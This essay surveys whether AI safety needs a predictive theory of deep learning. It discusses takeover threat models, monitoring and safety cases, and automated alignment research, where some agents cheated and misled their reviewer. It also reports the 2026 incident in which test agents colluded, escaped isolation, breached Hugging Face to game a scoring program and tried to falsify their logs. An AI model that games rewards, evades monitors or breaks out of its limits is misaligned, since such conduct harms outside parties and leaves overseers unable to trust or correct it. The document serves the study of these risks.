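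Theorists also study imaginary networks with infinitely many units, much as physicists derive the gas laws for an unlimited number of molecules. They have found two kinds of training in this limit. In "lazy" training, the network's internal representations hardly change, while in "rich" training, the network develops new ones to suit the data. Which kind occurs depends on how the designer scales the network's starting weights and output.

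Some predictions rest on measured regularities, of which scaling laws are the most useful. Another regularity concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises on either side of a low point. If the curvature is h and the learning rate is η, each training step multiplies a deviation x from the low point by 1 − ηh. Once h exceeds 2/η, the deviation changes sign at every step and grows, like the swings of a badly designed steam governor. With a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. In networks trained on all their data at each step, the curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Theorists have largely explained why training does not break down at this limit. The growing swings act as a kind of feedback by pushing the weights towards flatter regions.

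Theory has helped engineers most in choosing training settings. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with the network's width. Researchers used a theory of very wide networks to work out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly the same across widths. Developers can then tune a small model and use the result for a large one.

Networks with different designs often learn similar things. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If such similarities are common, a theory tested on one network is more likely to apply to others. However, how similar two networks appear depends on how researchers measure similarity.

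Nearly all of what can be predicted today concerns the course of training and quantities averaged over many weights or examples. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Emergent misalignment falls mostly in the psychological category, and a theory of curvature could hardly have predicted it.

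### Does the data determine what a model learns?

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Nearly all current alignment methods work by choosing what a model learns from, whether examples of good answers or people's ratings. But two networks can do equally well on the training data while working differently inside, and then behave differently in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably align a model through its data until they know how data shapes its internal structure.

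They support this with singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It treats learning as a calculation of which solutions are most probable given the data. For a large number of examples n, each solution has a score of about

nℓ + λ ln n,

and the solution with the lowest score wins. Here ℓ is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. More exactly, λ is lower when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

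Suppose a model could learn either what its developers intend or a simpler shortcut that fails in a few cases, and that the shortcut's loss is higher by 0.001 and its complexity lower by 10. The shortcut scores better as long as 0.001n is less than 10 ln n, which is true up to about n = 117,000 examples. If the shortcut fails a tenth as often, its extra loss is 0.0001 and it scores better up to about 1.4 million examples. A model can therefore learn the shortcut even when the intended behaviour fits the data better, and this is most likely when the two differ only in rare cases.

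It is unclear how far this applies to real training, which adjusts the weights step by step and does not necessarily find the most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks went from a simple solution to a complex one, as the theory suggests, but there the simple solution was a general rule and the complex one was memorising the examples. A bias towards simplicity can help developers as well as hurt them, and they would have to know which to expect.

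Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that trial and error is enough by arguing that steam engines needed thermodynamics once builders pushed them to extreme pressures. This example is weak, because boilers kept exploding for decades after thermodynamics was developed. Nuclear reactors, which they also cite, are a better example. The researchers also consider the objection that nobody will ever understand networks well enough, and concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

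### Studying models while they learn

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers study finished models too much and training too little. They set out three goals of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model from its training, intervening when training is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired property. Prediction is routine for loss but rare for almost every other property.

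One reason, according to work they cite, is that a smooth loss curve can consist of many sudden improvements in separate skills, which become visible only when researchers divide the examples by type. If thousands of skills each appear abruptly at different times, the average loss still falls smoothly.

Current methods cannot achieve even some simple goals. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in the real workforce. Training it on pictures with those proportions does not achieve this, and neither does any other known training method. Researchers have made more progress on memorisation, where a model repeats its training text word for word. They guessed beforehand that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later, more careful ones did. Still,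 nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise before training it.

### Can people predict a network only by running it?

If Worden is right that the only way to learn what a network will do is to run it, these efforts cannot succeed in the way that matters for safety. He adds that a slightly different question might get a completely different answer. He also thinks further training cannot help, because it only adds to what a theory would have to explain.

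The forecasts of loss show that the claim is too broad. Marin predicted the loss of a network with 25 billion weights before those weights existed. A complete description of the air in a room would be far longer than a list of a network's weights, yet engineers can calculate the air's pressure from its temperature, volume and amount. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about thermodynamics and genetics, where people make good statistical predictions about random processes.

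A trained network also differs from the unexplained multiplication table that Worden compares it to. There are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than a network has weights. A network that multiplied most of these pairs correctly could not have stored each answer separately, so it must have learned a shorter method, which researchers could try to find. They might discover that the method fails for certain numbers.

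These replies do not give Worden the proof he asks for, that certain outputs will never occur. A scaling law does not help anyone predict a single answer, just as the gas law does not help anyone predict the path of a single molecule. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the regularities of deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law that describes gravity on Earth also explains the orbit of the Moon. So the best current predictions are least reliable when a developer changes something important, which is when people would most want a theory.

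### Averages and rare cases

Some safety questions are about averages. A regulator may want to know how often a medical chatbot gives wrong advice, or roughly how large a model must be before it can help with a cyberattack. Researchers could answer such questions with better scaling laws for particular tests. Emergent misalignment also showed up in an average, since a fifth of the answers to the selected questions were bad, but nobody had thought to forecast that average.

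Rare failures are much harder to predict. Suppose a model answers one prompt in a million disastrously, and its loss on those answers is 10 instead of 2. This raises its average loss by 0.000008. Marin's very good forecast had an error of up to 0.2 per cent, which for a loss of about 2 is 0.004, or 500 times that increase. Even a perfect forecast of average loss would not reveal such failures, because a model with a few disastrous answers can have the same average loss as a model that is slightly worse at spelling.

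Physicists can sometimes use an average to calculate how often rare events occur, because their theory gives them the whole distribution. In an ordinary gas, for example, one or two molecules in a hundred million have more than 13 times the average energy. If learning mechanics could provide such a distribution for a model's behaviour, researchers could use it to calculate how often rare failures occur. Nobody has derived one for a large network. The straight line that Jones and colleagues use to forecast rare harmful answers comes from measurements, and nobody has explained when it should hold.

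The average over many training runs can mislead in another way. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained alike, apart from random differences, developed different internal mechanisms and handled unusual cases differently. If half of all runs produced a model that follows the intended rule and the other half produced one that follows a shortcut, a theory could correctly predict an average score of 50 per cent on the unusual cases, although every model scored close to 0 or 100. A developer who can afford only one large run would still have to find out which kind of model it had produced.

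## Must a theory come before AI systems that people could not stop?

The best current predictions of AI behaviour become unreliable when a developer changes something important. Perhaps the most important change would be moving from systems that people can stop to systems that they can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody could make this change safely without a predictive theory, and that nobody is close to having one. The leading AI developers mostly expect to proceed in small steps, testing and correcting each model before they build the next.

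### The argument from before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divide the development of AI into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Developers have to align a system before it can overpower people, because afterwards it could stop them from correcting it.
2. The alignment has to last once the system can overpower people, although its situation, and probably its way of thinking, will have changed.
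3. Nobody can safely test whether the alignment will last, because a failed test would kill everyone.
4. Developers who rely on earlier tests are therefore relying on a theory of how the system will change, even if they have never written it down.
5. No existing theory of AI is good enough for this, and new theories often fail the first time people use them in new conditions.

They conclude that developers should stop trying to build such systems and that governments should not let them continue.

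Their main example is a colleague called Bob, whom someone is thinking of making dictator of a country. Bob could first play dictator in a small town, but his neighbours would be watching and could still throw him out, so good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could instead trick an AI system into believing it could seize power. But a system that can be fooled this way is less capable than the one they are worried about, and a pretend weapon differs from one the system has built and understands.

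With a good enough theory of how AI systems think, researchers could design a simulation that puts a system in the same internal state as a real opportunity would, but their only evidence that the two states match would be the theory itself. Even a very successful theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, and one of its few known errors was about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. Yet it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light.

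The argument does not show that an AI system would try to overpower people. Soares expects this for a separate reason. He argues that training gives a system goals that only roughly match what its developers rewarded, as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream instead of a desire for as many descendants as possible. Other researchers dispute the comparison because evolution shaped how brains learn but did not train each brain directly. The argument still matters if a system might have such goals and developers could not find out in time.

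### Soares's three obstacles

Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, gives three reasons to doubt that a missing theory would be developed in time.

He expects a science of AI to make systems more powerful before it makes them safe. Researchers who learn how a network works will also learn what it does badly. Fixing those faults would make the system more capable, probably well before anyone knows how to give it the intended goals.

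Governments would also struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones. One company might report that its model almost never writes anything offensive, another that its model fails a test of deception, and a third that its AI systems will report one another's misbehaviour. Without a mature science, officials would have no good way to judge these claims, and the companies would have money and status on their side. Soares would have more confidence in teams that could hand-write small programs that do part of what trained networks do, and could identify strange failures before experiments revealed them.

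Finally, even a theory that fitted all the laboratory data would have to work on the critical try, the first use of a system whose failure nobody could recover from. He thinks a theory is necessary but may well not be enough, and he would prefer people to look for a good future another way. He does suggest that developers could lower the risk by giving a powerful system as modest a task as possible, since an imperfect theory can be good enough for a modest task, as Newton's mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit.

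A reader of the essay objected that the Wright brothers worked in the order that worries Soares, improving their gliders first and solving steering once they had a glider that flew well enough to practise on. Control probably usually develops in this order, but the Wrights could crash a glider and try again. The research on persona features, described earlier, is a small counterexample to Soares's prediction, because it helped correct a misaligned model and had no obvious use for making models more capable.

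### How trial and error can hide its own failures

Trial and error works when a failure is visible, leaves people able to respond and has a cause they can trace. Two familiar worries about AI are that a system's abilities might jump suddenly, or that it might behave well to deceive its developers. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that trial and error can also fail in less dramatic ways.

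Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some fix the errors, but it is easier to remove the messages and let the program fail silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect. Suppose that a model has 100 faults and that raters can see 80 of them. If training fixes 60 and teaches the model to conceal the other 20, 40 faults remain, and raters can see none of them. The model is better, but its developers have lost the means of improving it further.

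People may also fail to ask the right question. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, build it, find that it works perfectly and publish the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Another AI system could warn them, but they would have to know whether to believe it. Wentworth compares this person to a medieval lord who sees an enemy mixing gunpowder, which he has never heard of. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, the lord does not know enough to tell who is right. Wentworth also gives a real example, leaded petrol, which did harm that laboratory tests would not have revealed.

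Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, accepts most of this but does not accept that trial and error is certain to fail. He imagines a cautious team with a system of roughly human ability that already accepts correction in familiar situations. He puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about what the team wants. If these risks are independent, the team has a 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent, chance of avoiding all three. Harms calls the attempt reckless, and his numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a plan can be very dangerous without being provably hopeless.

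Harms also expected a system trained to accept correction to search its own thinking for faults. Wentworth replied in the comments that rewarding a model for reporting such searches may only teach it to write convincing reports. He argued that people who cannot measure something often measure something easier and misunderstand how the two are connected, so the measurement can make them more wrong. Harms answered that a teacher who sets harder algebra problems, leaves the room and asks for an explanation eventually has good reason to think the student understands. This is a fair point about ability, but marks are much weaker evidence of a student's motives.

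### What people can learn before the critical try

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted in 2022 that developers must succeed on the critical try, but thought they could learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures. Fermi's team had learned this way as their pile grew, though they also knew from theory which measurement to extrapolate. A commenter who agreed with Christiano added that there would probably be no single critical try.

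AI researchers can practice on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal. Because they planted the fault, they can check whether a test finds it and whether further training removes it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, expects experiments like these to provide the best future evidence for a training method (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

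Some researchers have become much more optimistic after watching several generations of models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

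### Growth without jumps

Google DeepMind bases the safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research effort. Developers could then prepare for the abilities they expect next, and would not need a method that works on an arbitrarily powerful system. They could tolerate occasional surprises, as long as each is confined to a narrow ability and the model does not go straight from being unable to do something to doing it reliably.

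The record supports this for broad measures of ability. Google DeepMind's researchers found that performance on a single task almost never jumps from chance to above 90 per cent in one step of scaling. The company recommends learning from accidents for most risks, but says that harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole need precautions before anyone has observed them. Its example is the calculation that a nuclear bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

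The assumption is also about research effort, not time. If AI systems take over the research, effort could increase very quickly. Google DeepMind's researchers use a simple model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If A is the efficiency of the software, then

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took four fifths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. No real system could do this, partly because research also needs experiments, but progress could become too fast for people to respond to even if the trend per unit of research stayed the same.

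The data do not settle whether λ is larger than β. For chess programs, one group estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its central estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. In an unstable system, the outcome depends on how long a correction takes compared with how long errors take to double. Google DeepMind says AI will have to speed up safety work as well, so its plan depends partly on automated safety research.

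Smooth growth in ability also does not guarantee smooth changes in behaviour. Suppose a system's goals give equal weight to gaining power and avoiding retraining, so it tries to seize power only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. As the system improves, that chance may rise smoothly from 1 to 20 to 45 per cent while it behaves perfectly, but at 55 per cent it will try to seize power. Developers who extrapolated from its earlier behaviour would not have expected the attempt.

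Real systems may not be so patient or so good at judging their chances. If some models overestimate their chances, they will act too early and fail, and developers will learn that the problem exists. Misaligned models have so far revealed the problem to developers. Hubinger notes that they put their bad intentions in their written reasoning and hide them poorly. He expects more capable models to hide them better.

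### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that there will be a moment after which people cannot stop AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish intelligence from power. A system needs access to money, machines and institutions to have much effect on the world, and people decide whether to grant that access. Organisations usually take decades to adopt an important technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they can audit, restrict and monitor it along the way. So people would hand over power through many separate decisions, and could learn from each one before making the next.

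This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats intelligence as magic. It also describes how dangerous industries normally work, since nobody puts an untested program in charge of a power station. But slow adoption protects people only from systems that stay where their developers put them. A system may gain access that nobody gave it, and in 2026 AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers. The argument also assumes that companies will keep handing over power slowly even when faster competitors may be making money.

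### From the steam engine to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be. Its five marks are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check.

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), Roger Dearnaley tried to quantify the scale by estimating how much work each problem took.

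| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| The Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

These figures are very rough, because Dearnaley got them by asking language models, whose estimates for AI safety barely overlapped. He concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than Apollo, and that researchers may have done 10 to 20 per cent of it. In his breakdown for steam, developing thermodynamics took only 500 to 1,200 person-years, whereas boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000. P versus NP has taken less work than either steam or Apollo and is still unsolved, because it seems to need an idea that nobody has had. People who want a theory first tend to think that alignment is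 this kind of problem.

Hubinger thinks the problem is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed at that. But he sees little evidence against the Apollo level of the scale, because developers have hardly met the hard parts yet. They can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable. They have also done little training on tasks such as running a business for years, which would reward a model for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he gave a 20 to 25 per cent chance that training of this kind would lead to catastrophe, and such training remains his greatest concern.

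A commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that the evidence so far is less limited than Hubinger claims, since today's models are already quite intelligent and do not pursue goals ruthlessly. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that capable systems will act as if they cared about outcomes. But Hubinger is concerned about a kind of training that those models have mostly not had.

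One of the next steps Hubinger recommends for researchers is getting better at predicting how a model will generalise from its training, because developers may eventually have to train a system correctly without being able to check the result. So even a researcher whose job is to correct models by trial and error expects to need predictions, though he would settle for much less than a complete theory.

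In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens objects to the optimism about steam engines. He asks the reader to imagine building the first steam-powered vehicle in 1765 and dying if anything goes wrong. Steam pumps had never needed brakes, so experience with them would not have suggested any. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did build such a vehicle in 1769, without brakes, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens thinks AI developers could fail in the same way. The methods that worked on one model might need only a small change to work on the next, but developers might never get the chance to make it. A company could also skip fairly easy safety work for fear of losing to a competitor.

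A commenter replied that if developers get only one try, alignment is harder than the steam engine. The disagreement is mostly about what the scale measures. Brakes are easy to invent after the first crash but quite hard to think of before it, so the same problem can belong near either end of the scale, depending on how many crashes people can tolerate.

### Could AI systems do the missing research?

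Many developers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith writes that controlling what AI systems want will require significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI labour will speed up. But Soares expects AI systems to help increase capability long before they can help with alignment.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a large test of the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, and used automated researchers powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to try to train each fault out of a small open model. Five of these researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared their results.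 They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any of the test questions.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed on each of three to five tests. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test of each fault secret. The best-scoring methods improved on the original model for all ten faults on the secret tests. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every fault, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

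For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The automated researchers beat the best human proposal for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving them human ideas to start from made no clear difference. But the people could not see their results and try again, while the automated figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck alone would raise it. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

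In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best method used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of test, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

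Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an automated researcher tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, so the figure includes only cheating that one copy of the model recognised in the work of another. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best involved cheating.

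These results are impressive, but they do not supply the missing theory. The automated researchers did trial and error faster and more cheaply than people can, on faults that people had already learned to measure. Two of the three human researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the models involved, but they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge, and that automated researchers have nothing to improve if a fault has no test.

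In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this limit matters. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. Someone still has to decide whether good test results mean that the next system is safe, and there is no known correct answer to check that decision against. If people train these AI systems by rewarding work that looks convincing, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that people don't notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in other sciences, but here developers might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

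Pieces of evidence that are each sound can still mislead when combined. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, then reads ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, so the risk is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the risk is 33 per cent. Papers written by copies of one AI model would probably put the risk at some unknown point between these two figures.

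AI systems could also try to develop a theory, which people might check by testing its predictions even if they could not follow the reasoning. Biologists came to trust AlphaFold2 in much the same way. But people could test the predictions only on systems they can still stop, so they would again have to judge whether the theory holds for systems they can't. Hubinger supports automated research but also wants people to work on the hard problems themselves, partly so that they can recognise a good answer.

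### Which premises people dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks developers should build an unstoppable system before aligning it, or test one by letting it try to take over. Researchers also largely agree that no adequate theory exists. They disagree mostly about how much later conditions will differ from the last ones people can test, and whether developers need a theory to bridge that gap. Garriga-Alonso and Google DeepMind expect each step to be small enough to extrapolate from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is one decisive step. Yudkowsky and Soares think the situation changes completely once an AI system has a real chance to take over, even if that chance arrives gradually.

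The case for needing a theory first would weaken if researchers repeatedly published correct forecasts of how the next model would behave in untested situations. It would weaken further if auditors could reliably find goals that another team had hidden in models more capable than the auditors. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that none of those models had a real chance to take over. That reply would make their view very hard to refute, but that difficulty follows from their premise that nobody can safely run the decisive test.

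The case for small steps would be weaker if a method that had worked on several generations of models failed on the next without warning, if many unrelated abilities jumped at once, or if researchers examining a model's internals found a hidden goal that months of behavioural tests had missed. A long run of good behaviour would do little to settle the disagreement, because developers who correct each model expect their methods to produce it, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it from any capable system that does not yet think it can win.

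## What do AI developers rely on in place of a theory, and how has it held?

AI developers who plan to correct each model before building the next must decide when a model is safe enough to train further or release, without a predictive theory of its behaviour. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, staged release, monitoring and safety cases. Each of these requires some knowledge of the model, though much less than a predictive theory would provide. Several accidents in 2026 tested whether that knowledge was enough.

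### Capability thresholds

A developer that uses capability thresholds decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests each model for them, and adds safeguards once a model reaches a set level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

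Below the thresholds, the safety argument rests on what a model cannot do, as with the furnace that cannot deliver more than 6,000 watts. If a model cannot break into a computer, nobody has to know what it would do with that ability. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, once accepted this argument for models that lacked the abilities needed to cause an irreversible loss of human control, but said that much more capable models might require other kinds of evidence. Above a threshold, safety depends on what the model will do and whether the safeguards will hold.

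Developers also have to list the right abilities and be able to measure them. In 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Both turned out to matter in July 2026.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below a threshold or had the required safeguards in place. Anthropic later found it harder to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and began to rely more on written reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, so that it would not depend on capability assessments alone. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and is organised around a safety roadmap, risk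 reports and outside review.

A report can cover a danger that nobody set a threshold for, but it leaves more to the company's judgement than a threshold does. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility, and that the change broke promises people had relied on.

### Staged release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research on isolated computers, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI hopes problems will appear while few people use the model and the company can still withdraw it.

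This worked well for a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a small group of employees used the model and saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

Staged release assumes that failures will appear on a small scale first, and that the first stage is safe. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it discovered that agents in the research stage had probably broken into another company.

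### Monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can use other AI systems to check this reasoning for signs of trouble. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI expanded that August. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

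OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

An operator who relies on monitoring does not have to forecast what the model will do, but the monitoring has to be accurate and the correction has to come in time. Training can make monitoring less accurate, because a model penalized for writing that it intends to cheat may learn to cheat without saying so. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*.

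### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". In saying so, OpenAI came close to conceding Worden's point that a safety case needs a theory.

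OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to remove opportunities for models to cheat in training tasks, attack their own isolation systems to find gaps, and keep records that agents cannot alter. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to each have the power to veto a training run, and for the run to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training.

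Much of a safety case describes the safeguards that would limit the damage if the model misbehaved. This part requires good evidence that the safeguards will work, but not a theory of the model. That evidence is hard to get when the model is better than most people at finding gaps in safeguards.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had an accident during a safety test, as happened at Chernobyl. It was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the usual safeguards, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

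In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents reached the internet through a shared software server on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but the main model was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so the rules for release would not have covered it.

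Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack because they thought it would help the group, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

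Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the program would check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, there was no such check.

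Researchers had foreseen this in general terms. OpenAI had studied for a decade how AI systems cheat to earn rewards, and The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Anyone who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score could have guessed that some would cheat. But OpenAI called the events "rare and unexpected", and said this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. As with the chess champion, the agents' goal was easier to predict than the specific actions that caused the damage.

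OpenAI also had the data for a better forecast. When it searched its training records after the accident, it found that in one of the research model's training runs, agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious ones, such as those sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI plotted these trends only then, whereas Fermi's team plotted its readings while the pile grew. Plotted earlier, the trends would still have been only empirical regularities, but they might have been reason enough to stop the run.

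Its staff and alarms had picked up several warnings as well:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alarm detected agents scanning the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
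| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of the shared server, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face caught the attack itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm on 19 July came eight days after the first break-in, and only because agents were also attacking OpenAI's systems.

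OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. METR found that many tried to falsify the records of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. But OpenAI made this claim after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind. METR could not confirm the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside the agreed scope of the investigation.

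People could correct most of the harm. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt its compromised systems and shut down the research model. But the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which is harder to undo.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's models also escaped from tests and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public account of its own incident.

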